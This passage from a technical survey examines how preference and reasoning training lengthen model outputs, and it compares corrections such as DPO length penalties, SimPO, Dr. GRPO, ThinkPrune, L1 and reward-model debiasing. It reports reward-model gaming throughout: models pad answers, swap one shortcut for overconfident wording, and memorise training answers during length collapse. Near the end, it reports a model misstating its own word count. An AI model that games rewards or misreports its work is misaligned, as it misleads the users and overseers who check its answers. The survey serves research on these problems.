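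*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of most lengths in its training data. Singhal and colleagues also found longer answers after DPO on all three datasets they tested, although the increase on RLCD was small.

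The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained model wrote itself. A developer who checked only the training data would therefore have seen little sign of the problem.

### Penalising length in DPO

Park and colleagues add a length cost to the goal from which DPO is derived, so that training maximises reward minus α for every token, minus the drift penalty. The best model for that goal satisfies

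P(y) ∝ P₀(y) × e^((reward − α × length) / β)

Rearranging this gives the reward as β × log(P(y) / P₀(y)) + α × length, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, which leaves

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l) + α × (length of w − length of l))

The added term discourages length, although it looks like a bonus for it. When the preferred answer is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from the pair. At the start of training, r is zero for both answers, and without the added term every pair has a weight of 0.5 in the update. With α at 0.01, a pair has a weight of 0.27 if its preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

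In the dialogue experiment, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The regularised model improved steadily for two passes and finished with a higher win rate at almost half the length, even though the judge, GPT-4, favours longer answers.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) later tested Park and colleagues' method in four set-ups with larger models and found smaller benefits. The method's length-controlled win rate ranged from 0.6 points below ordinary DPO's to 2.3 points above. Since that measure already corrects for length, the comparison mainly shows that the penalty did little for quality. This kind of penalty also treats every token alike, so answers that omit needed steps or caveats are a sign that α is too high.

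### Averaging over tokens

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, drops the starting model from the formula and replaces the sum with an average:

loss = −log σ(β × average log P(w) − β × average log P(l) − γ)

The average is taken over the tokens in each answer, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer has to win.

The average matters because log-probabilities are negative, so their sum falls with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the sum is −69 for a 100-token answer and −139 for a 200-token answer. If raters preferred the longer answer, training would have to raise the average probability of its tokens from 0.5 to above 0.71 to rank it first by the sum. The two answers start equal when ranked by the average, so a small increase is enough.

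Without averaging, SimPO produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in one set-up and from 32.1% to 19.1% in another. DPO partly offsets the problem by comparing the trained model with the starting model. The correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with averaging.

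These correlations are a poor guide to how much a model will write. Neither method lengthened the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which averaged 1,899 characters before this training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. Its maker had already post-trained that model, which may be why Meng and colleagues didn't see the doubling that Park and colleagues did. SimPO did lengthen Gemma-2-9B's answers by 17%. Averaging removes an advantage that the formula gives longer answers, but a model can still learn from the pairs that raters like them.

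*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a different correction, which changes how an answer's extra tokens count towards its likelihood. This correction shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

### Repairing the reward model

Developers who use a separate reward model can try to remove its bias toward longer answers. The simplest way is to balance the preference data, which assumes that the bias comes from too many pairs in which the longer answer is preferred. Singhal and colleagues discarded such pairs until, for example, preferred answers were 20 tokens longer as often as they were 20 tokens shorter.

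On Stack, balancing the data by length worked better than any other method tested. Answers fell to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, so it had learned almost nothing without length to rely on. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Accuracy close to 50% after balancing is a clear sign that the data contain too little information besides length for the reward model to use.

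Another approach trains a separate component to capture length, then discards it. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a large reward model together with a small one that received a noisy version of the text. They assumed that the small model would learn only crude patterns such as length, so the large one could learn quality. They then used only the large one to score answers when training the language model. With one starting model, answers were about 15% shorter than after ordinary training, and their win rate against the longer ones in human comparisons was 57%, counting ties as half.

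Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it. The method also relies on the fragile assumption that one of its components captures only bias. In their tests, that component predicted 56.4% of preferences with 560 million parameters and 66.7% with 7.1 billion, close to the main component's 67.5%. The larger version had probably learned a good deal about quality, which the method would then discard.

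### Subtracting length after training

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores. Huang and colleagues did this in 2025 by estimating the usual reward for answers of similar length and subtracting it from each answer's score. The method assumes that the trend linking length to reward across many prompts is bias.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this correction on five reward models, using each to pick the best of several candidate answers. On one set of chat prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model has to choose between, the four newer models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than their original bias towards longer ones. On mathematics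 problems, all five favoured longer answers, and one reward model's choices became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

The overall correlation between length and score combines differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. An essay prompt gets longer answers than a trivia question, and it may also get higher scores. Subtracting the overall trend corrects for differences between prompts, which never affect which answer is chosen, and can bias the comparison between answers to the same prompt.

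Fein and colleagues intervene inside the reward model instead. They average its internal activations separately for padded and concise correct answers, and take the difference as a direction that represents length. They then remove the part of the activation that lies along that direction before the model computes a score. This assumes that a single direction captures most of the bias. When they chose among 64 candidate answers per prompt, the average strength of the correlation within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on chat and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

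The direction may not transfer well between kinds of task, since the team built a new one from chat answers for the chat test. Largely the same researchers also designed this method and compared it with Huang and colleagues' method. Checking the correlation separately for answers to each prompt, on more than one type of task, is a good way to detect failure in either method.

### Making rewards independent of length

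In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) correct for length while training the reward model. They reason that if length has no causal effect on quality, the rewards for short, medium and long answers should have the same distribution. Their method, causal regularisation, sorts answers into bins by length and adds a penalty for every pair of bins whose reward distributions differ.

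In experiments with Llama-3 8B, the method gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Stronger regularisation made the reward model favour short answers more. This helps as long as it offsets a bias towards long answers, but a reward model that consistently ranks the shortest answers first has a new bias towards short ones.

The assumption is too strong if longer answers are better on average, because the penalty then removes a real difference in quality from the reward. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones, so preferred answers can be longer overall. They note that matching distributions is necessary but not sufficient to free a reward of length effects.

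A straight-line penalty, such as the 0.2 points per 100 tokens in the Jupiter example, assumes that the 500th token adds as much undeserved reward as the 50th. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict reward from length alone. They found that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. They then alternated between updating this curve and training the reward model to give rewards uncorrelated with it.

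The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues had each reward model relabel the same 8,000 pairs and then trained an assistant on them with DPO. ODIN is an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer answer was preferred | Accuracy when the shorter answer was preferred | Assistant's tokens per answer | Length-controlled win rate |
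|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Straight-line penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

The fitted curve produced the shortest answers and the highest win rate. The reward model's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%, because gains on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter roughly offset losses on pairs where it was longer. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden this effect. If accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred answer rose well above accuracy on the other pairs, the correction would have gone too far.

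Like causal regularisation, the method treats everything that length can predict as bias. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often have good reason to prefer detail, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

### What can replace the padding

A developer can easily overcorrect a length bias, even after measuring it correctly. Suppose a reward model again adds 0.2 points per 100 tokens, and the developer subtracts 0.5 points per 100 tokens. A bare 60-token estimate of the number of piano tuners in Chicago has a quality of 1.5, and a 260-token answer that includes the assumptions has a quality of 2.0. After the correction they score 1.32 and 1.22, so training would favour the bare estimate, which the reader can't check.

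A length count reveals answers that are too short. Lamparth and colleagues describe a less visible failure, in which a model that can no longer use one shortcut switches to another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a modern reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
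| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Steyvers and colleagues used the third measure, on which guessing scores 0.5. When answers became 17% shorter, trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and the tone became more confident. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have seen shorter answers and no loss of accuracy. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

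Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedges take up tokens, while reward models tend to score confident wording highly. Fein and colleagues found support for the second part, as all five of their reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with an expression of doubt. But this may not explain the loss of accuracy, since the model might also have stopped writing out facts or steps that helped it find the answer. The experiment used one small model and a heavy penalty, so the damage may be larger or smaller in other systems.

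This tradeoff is bad for whoever checks the answers, because the shorter answers are wrong more often and leave out the expressions of doubt that would have prompted a check.

Standard tests of reward models can't rule out this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. A model trained on the repaired reward will write answers unlike those in the set, and testing on the set doesn't show how the repair will affect these new answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the repaired reward model to train an assistant, or to select among its answers, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on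 correcting preference training had measured the effect on confidence in the resulting answers.

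## How reasoning training lengthens the trace, and how to limit it

In reasoning training, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, so there is no rater who might prefer a longer answer, but outputs usually grow anyway. When DeepSeek applied this training directly to a base model to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model's outputs grew longer as training went on. This may be partly because the model was learning to reflect on its work, as people often assumed, since longer reasoning can solve more problems and so earn more reward. But some training objectives also favour longer outputs because of how they are calculated, whether or not the extra tokens help.

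### Longer attempts that earn more reward

Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at a problem using about 500 tokens each, and another 50 using about 2,000. It succeeds in 20% of the short attempts and 40% of the long ones, so 20 of its 30 correct attempts are long. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the correct ones, so long attempts become more common even though length is not part of the reward.

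*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, notes that performance improved as outputs grew significantly longer during training. The team considered the growth excessive because long outputs are expensive and people often dislike them.

In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 34.4% of the problems on five benchmarks after training to imitate worked solutions, using an average of 518 tokens. After reasoning training, it solved 39.3% using 745 tokens. Accuracy rose by about a seventh and length by 44%, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra tokens were needed for the extra accuracy.

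### How dividing by length favours long mistakes

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. Each right attempt earns a reward, R, of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The advantage of an attempt is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

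If four of eight attempts are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right attempts have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Training then maximises

J = (1/G) × Σ over attempts of [(1/T) × Σ over tokens of min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)]

G is the number of attempts, and T is the number of tokens in an attempt. For each token, ρ is its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the version that wrote the attempt. Clipping ρ to a narrow range around 1 limits how far one update can move a token's probability.

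The bias comes from dividing by T. At the start of an update ρ is 1, so each token counts for A / T. Two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, both with an advantage of −1, receive −0.01 and −0.001 per token. Both totals are −1, so the longer answer gets no extra penalty for its length, and training discourages each of its tokens a tenth as much. Among right answers, the division favours the short ones.

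In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It replaces T with a constant, such as the maximum output length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to problems that nearly every attempt solves or nearly every attempt fails. If four of eight attempts were right and the constant were 2,000, the weights would be as follows.

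| Attempt | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.00025 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.00025 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.00025 |

The important change is that every token in a wrong answer now gets the same penalty. The smaller numbers in the last column don't matter, because a developer can offset them with larger updates.

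Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Outputs lengthened under both while the reward was rising, as they would if longer attempts solved more problems. After the reward levelled off, outputs kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of reasoning performance. Liu and colleagues plot these lengths but don't give a percentage reduction.

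Liu and colleagues found the same bias in code for PPO, an older method. All five open-source implementations they inspected divided by output length, although PPO's formula does not. Some researchers who reported growing outputs under PPO had therefore trained with the bias without knowing it.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that spreading the reward evenly over tokens is the main cause of longer outputs. They used GRPO to train a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. During training, the model's right answers grew slightly longer and its wrong answers grew much longer. When they trained only on right attempts, both kinds stayed about the same length. This doesn't establish their conclusion, because leaving out wrong attempts removes much more than the division by length. Leaving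 them out also reduced the model's accuracy on the puzzles from 71.4% to 53.6%.

### How the same division can shorten outputs

Removing the division by length doesn't always make outputs shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole attempts instead of single tokens. With commonly used settings, GSPO clips more wrong attempts than right ones, so the right attempts dominate each update. Because dividing by length favours the shortest right attempts, outputs can shrink until the model no longer reasons enough.

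LUSPO corrects GSPO's length bias by multiplying each attempt's contribution by its length, which cancels the division by length. Dr. GRPO makes essentially the same repair to GRPO, but LUSPO's outputs were 51% to 63% longer than GSPO's and more accurate. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether right or wrong attempts have more influence on the update.

The LUSPO team considers the bias in plain GRPO minor because right and wrong attempts roughly balance. Although the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, the bias can still lengthen wrong answers relative to right ones, as Samineni and colleagues observed.

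A third team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) at PayPal, found longer outputs and better results after changing how much credit each token gets. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that GRPO gives an equals sign as much credit as the step that decides the argument. Their method, MCPO, gives more of the credit in a successful attempt to tokens where the model's two most likely choices were close in probability. The table shows both methods' average results on competition mathematics.

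| Model | Change in training | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO to LUSPO | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO to LUSPO | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| MiniCPM5-2B-Base | GRPO to MCPO | 1,208 | 3,275 | 29.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO to MCPO | 1,621 | 3,697 | 23.0% | 27.8% |

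The bias that Dr. GRPO corrects can't explain the growth in answer length under MCPO, because the PayPal team's code divides by the total number of tokens in the batch instead of each attempt's own length. Runs with longer answers scored higher, with correlations of 0.87 across ten MiniCPM runs and 0.97 across six Qwen runs. The improvement over GRPO tended to be larger where answers had lengthened more, but there were too few runs for this trend to be statistically significant.

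Neither study shows that length caused the improvement. The PayPal team says that its experiments don't separate the effect of better credit assignment from that of longer reasoning, and that doing so would require a comparison at equal length. Two of its GRPO runs produced unusually short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens, and MCPO's largest gains were over those two. Some of MCPO's advantage may therefore come from avoiding answers that are too short.

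The choice of training problems also affects output length. In the LUSPO experiments, a vision-language model's outputs became much shorter when it was trained with GSPO on one dataset, but grew longer under the same algorithm when harder mathematics problems were added.

### When extra tokens help

Extra reasoning seems to help most on problems that a model can solve only some of the time. The PayPal team sorted problems by how often the GRPO-trained model solved them, then compared GRPO and MCPO on separate attempts. For MiniCPM, MCPO added about 12 percentage points on problems that GRPO solved in some but no more than 75% of attempts. It added 2.6 points on problems that GRPO never solved and 1.1 on those it solved more than 75% of the time. Average answer length roughly doubled or more on every benchmark, so the model probably spent many extra tokens on problems it could already solve.

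The effect of shortening Kimi k1.5's reasoning also depended on the difficulty of the test. The full reasoning version scored 77.5% on the AIME mathematics contest and 96.2% on MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems. A version trained for shorter reasoning scored 60.8% on AIME, a drop of 16.7 points, and 94.6% on MATH-500, a drop of 1.6 points.

Researchers use "overthinking" to describe reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. One way to measure it is to train a model to write less and see whether its accuracy falls. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On MATH-500, the easier of two test sets, training cut the model's average output by about two-thirds, from 5,560 tokens to 1,938, while accuracy went from 82.9% to 83.2%. On AIME, output fell by a similar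 proportion, from 15,484 tokens to 5,631, and accuracy fell from 29.4% to 27.1%.

Reasoning models also overthink questions that need hardly any reasoning. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study by DatologyAI, cites a Nous Research finding that these models use hundreds of tokens on simple knowledge questions.

Words such as "wait" and "let's check" are not reliable signs that a long trace contains useful reasoning. In their paper on Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues found such language in the output of DeepSeek's base model, before any reasoning training. R1-Zero used it more often, but the responses that contained it were not necessarily more accurate.

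### A hard limit on tokens

ThinkPrune uses the simplest control, which is to give no reward for anything after a set number of tokens:

reward = 1 if a correct answer appears within the first L tokens, and 0 otherwise

The prompt also includes the limit. With L at 2,000, a right answer at token 1,900 earns the full reward and one at token 2,100 earns nothing. Outputs shorter than the limit earn no extra reward, so L largely determines how much the training shortens outputs. A limit far below the model's usual length can remove most of the reward and do lasting damage to accuracy.

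For this reason, Hou and colleagues lowered the limit in three rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each round, they continued from the saved version of the model with the shortest outputs among those that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy on older AIME problems. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
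|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

Only the first model lost no accuracy, and it was the only one that had not already been through reasoning training. It first learned from right and wrong attempts during ThinkPrune, which may have offset a loss from the shorter outputs. The other two rows are therefore a better guide to how much accuracy is lost by shortening outputs. Hou and colleagues describe the loss as about 2%, but the table shows losses of 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points.

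Another team created DeepScaleR by giving the first model in the table ordinary reasoning training. This raised its accuracy by nine points and cut its output by 43%, so reasoning training doesn't always lengthen outputs. A model that starts by imitating very long traces may have plenty to cut, and a generous limit on output length during training also penalises attempts that never finish.

Lowering the limit in stages helped the two small models. DeepScaleR ended 1.5 points more accurate, with slightly shorter outputs, than when Hou and colleagues set the limit at 2,000 from the start. Lowering it in stages made no such difference to QwQ-32B.

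Without a 2,000-token cutoff during testing, all three trained models still exceeded the limit, averaging more than 5,000 tokens on AIME. They seem to have learned to leave out some steps while still working longer on hard problems. In one example, the original model used 453 tokens to interpret the question and reached its 2,000-token limit before it found its mistake. The trained model interpreted the question in 166 tokens and solved the problem.

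### A target length in the prompt

A fixed limit gives everyone the same trade-off between cost and accuracy. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead trained a model to follow a length set by the user. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,500 tokens" to each training problem, with a random target between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

reward = C − α × |target − length|

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. A right answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. It would have to miss by more than 3,333 tokens to earn less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length.

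This version, L1-Exact, penalises outputs that are too short as well as those that are too long, so the model learns to fill its budget even when the problem is easy. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum:

reward = C × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

With the same α, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 at the maximum length, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. A wrong answer gets zero at any length, so shortening it doesn't raise its reward.

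Aggarwal and Welleck built L1-Exact and L1-Max from DeepScaleR. L1-Exact was about one percentage point less accurate than a version of DeepScaleR trained with a 4,000-token limit and no length target. L1-Max was as accurate as that version, and sometimes used half as many tokens as L1-Exact.

Much shorter targets reduce accuracy more. L1-Max solved 46.2% of problems on four mathematics benchmarks with an average of 720 tokens. In Hou and colleagues' tests on a similar set, DeepScaleR solved 65.7% with 5,914 tokens, so an eightfold cut in length came with a loss of nearly 20 points. L1-Max still did better at that length than an ordinary model of the same size, which solved 41.0% with 752 tokens.

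The headline error of about 3% on mathematics overstates how precisely the model controls length, because it is the error in the average, where outputs that are too long and too short cancel out. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On subjects outside mathematics, even the average was off by 20% to 40%.

At least one company, Korea's Naver, has used the method in a released model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained the model for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward and another 100 with L1-Max. It used five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens instead of random targets.

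### A penalty relative to other attempts

The right length varies from problem to problem, and a developer can't set a limit for each one by hand. Kimi k1.5's length reward compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Right answers receive λ. Wrong answers receive λ or 0, whichever is lower, so they can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. If attempts at a problem range from 400 to 1,000 tokens, the length terms are:

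| Tokens | Calculation of λ | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 − 0 / 600 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 700 | 0.5 − 300 / 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 − 600 / 600 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The team multiplies this term by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. With a weight of 0.2, the three right answers would receive rewards of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, so even the longest would score well above any wrong answer. The model isn't penalized for problems that need long solutions, because all of its attempts at them are long.

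However, the formula doesn't depend on how much the lengths differ. Right answers of 990, 995 and 1,000 tokens would also get 0.5, 0 and −0.5, although a ten-token difference is negligible. The formula has no minimum length either, so the shortest right answer in each group still earns a bonus however short the outputs become.

GRPO can make a relative length penalty much stronger than you would expect from its weight. If all three attempts are right, their rewards of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 differ only because of length. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. A weight of 0.02 would give the same advantages, so on problems that the model always solves, length alone determines the update. Kimi k1.5 avoids this in its own training by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

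The Kimi team found that a length penalty could slow learning early in training, so it trained without one at first and added it later. The version with shorter reasoning scored 60.8% on AIME and 94.6% on MATH-500, which gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by shortening. These scores don't isolate the penalty's effect, because the team also shortened reasoning in other ways, including merging models.

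Wang and colleagues describe two ways in which length penalties can fail. In length collapse, outputs shrink rapidly while the reward keeps rising, because the model memorises answers to the training problems instead of working them out. Under a penalty based on a cosine curve, Qwen2.5-7B's outputs on MATH-500 averaged 291 tokens with 63.4% accuracy, compared with 536 tokens and 78.2% accuracy after ordinary GRPO. In training collapse, which they observed with a different penalty, the reward falls along with the length. A developer who watched only the training reward would therefore miss length collapse.

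Their alternative is to score concision with a separate model, which judges whether a solution repeats itself or contains irrelevant steps:

reward = R × [1 + α × c × (s + d)]

R is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it multiplies everything else, so a concise wrong answer gets no reward. The concision score is c, and α sets the overall strength. The term s declines during training. The term d is larger for problems that the model usually solves, so the incentive to be concise is weaker on hard problems. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 8.1% and shortened its outputs by 19.9%.

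*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also warns that accuracy can collapse abruptly as outputs shorten, often early in training. It describes GRPO-λ, a method that penalises length only on problems where enough of the model's attempts are correct. This fits the evidence on difficulty, because extra tokens help least on those problems.

### Training on concise examples

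Another option is to choose training data that teaches a model to be concise from the start. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* tests this on small models that answer questions about images. DatologyAI, which ran the study, sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the result.

The company compares models by the computation they need for each correct answer:

cost per correct answer = 2 × parameters × output tokens / accuracy

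Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons before answering, averaged 1,284 tokens per answer and 70.4% accuracy over 20 tests. At two operations per parameter per token, that is about 14.6 trillion operations per correct answer (2 × 4 billion × 1,284 / 0.704). DatologyAI's model of the same size wrote about 30 tokens per answer, reached 69.1% accuracy and needed 0.41 trillion operations per correct answer, 35 times fewer.

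That ratio is weak evidence of the data's effect, because the two models differ in many other ways. The better comparison is with a model that DatologyAI trained in the same way on uncurated data. At 4 billion parameters, curation reduced the computation per correct answer from 0.96 to 0.41 trillion operations and raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points. Across all sizes, the curated models were 17.55 points more accurate than the uncurated ones at equal output length. Much of the improvement therefore came from better answers rather than shorter ones.

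Long reasoning still had some advantages. DatologyAI divided the tests into eight groups by the ability they measure. At 2 billion parameters, the reasoning model beat the curated one in four groups, but at 4 billion it did so in only one. Each 4-billion-parameter model also correctly answered some questions that the other got wrong. Curated data may be a good way to avoid padding on questions with short answers, but the study doesn't show that it can replace reasoning on problems as hard as AIME's.

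### Whether the final answer grows too

Most people who check a model's work see only its final answer, but few studies of reasoning training measure the answer's length separately from the trace's. Hou and colleagues count the tokens in both together, and Kimi k1.5's length penalty also covers both. A model could reduce such a penalty by shortening either one.

L1 offers the most direct evidence on whether longer reasoning also lengthens the final answer. Aggarwal and Welleck compared the number of tokens in the model's reasoning with the number in its answer and found that the ratio stayed fairly stable as the budget changed. With small budgets, the answer was often just the result. It lengthened with the trace, then levelled off at the largest budgets while the trace kept growing. This suggests that longer reasoning brings a somewhat longer answer, up to a point. However, the evidence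 comes from one small model solving mathematics problems, and the training reward applied to the combined length of the trace and answer.

On YapBench's easy questions, turning on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect on the surplus text in final answers. That test compares settings within finished models, so it doesn't measure how reasoning training changed them. To measure that, a developer would have to save versions of a model throughout reasoning training, ask each one the same everyday questions, and count only the words in its final answers.

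## Getting shorter answers from a finished model

Most people who rely on a language model can't retrain it, but they can ask for a shorter answer, cut the output off at a fixed point, change a setting, have a model condense a draft, or arrange the answer so that most readers can stop early.

The easiest way to get a shorter answer is to ask for one in the prompt, for example with "Answer in 100 words or fewer". This instruction applies to the final answer but not to the reasoning trace, which can still grow. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write a draft in its trace, count the words and revise it, so a shorter answer can come with a longer trace.

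### Whether models obey a length instruction

In 2024, leading models often broke length limits. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan et al., 2024) tested them on 802 prompts from AlpacaEval. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that three strong models had given to the same prompt without a limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37.0%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much weaker model, did so only 7.0% of the time, so the stronger models were probably capable of meeting the limits.

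The team also trained models to follow length limits by adding limits to the prompts in ordinary preference pairs. Suppose raters preferred a 200-word answer to an 80-word one. If the prompt sets a limit of 210 words, the 200-word answer is still preferred. If the limit is 120 words, the 80-word answer is preferred because the other is too long. Llama-2-70B exceeded 65.8% of limits after ordinary DPO and 7.1% after training with these extra pairs. Like L1's training on length targets, this method teaches models to follow a stated length rather than to write briefly by default. Without a limit in the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 303 words before this training and 285 after it.

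By 2025, models usually stayed under a maximum but rarely hit an exact length. Zhang and colleagues gave 26 models targets from 16 to 8,192 words and scored exact targets as follows:

score = 100 × e^(−2d) if the answer is too long, or 100 × e^(−5d) if it is too short

where d is the size of the miss as a fraction of the target. An answer 10% too long scores 82 and one 10% too short scores 61. The best model, o3-mini, averaged 75.4, and 23 of the 26 scored below 60. On a similar scale for "at most" instructions, 19 models averaged above 90. Those scores flatter the models, because many answers would fit within 4,096 or 8,192 words without any instruction.

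Models also misreported the length of their answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a word count after each answer, GLM-4-9B-Chat repeated the number from the instruction even when its answer was a different length. Anyone who needs a firm limit should count the words with a program.

The wording of the instruction matters too. *BeLLMan* (2025) compares three phrasings for summaries by Gemma-3 27B, and "summarize in exactly N words" came closest to the target length. For GPT-5, *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists instructions that worked badly, including vague requests, minimum lengths, limits in characters or sentences, and limits of 100 or 200 words, which were too generous to constrain the answer. A good instruction therefore sets a word count well below what the model would otherwise write.

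Newer models still differ widely in how well they keep to a length limit. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to turn ten to twelve invented military documents into a planning brief of at most 3,000 words. They warned in the prompt that graders would not see anything beyond the limit. Thirteen models still went over at least once, and 289 of the 660 briefs (44%) were too long. Claude Opus 5 went over in 27 of its 30 briefs. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 5,239 words and never wrote fewer than 4,326. GPT-6 Astra never went over and averaged nearly 700 words under the limit.

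### What a word limit leaves out

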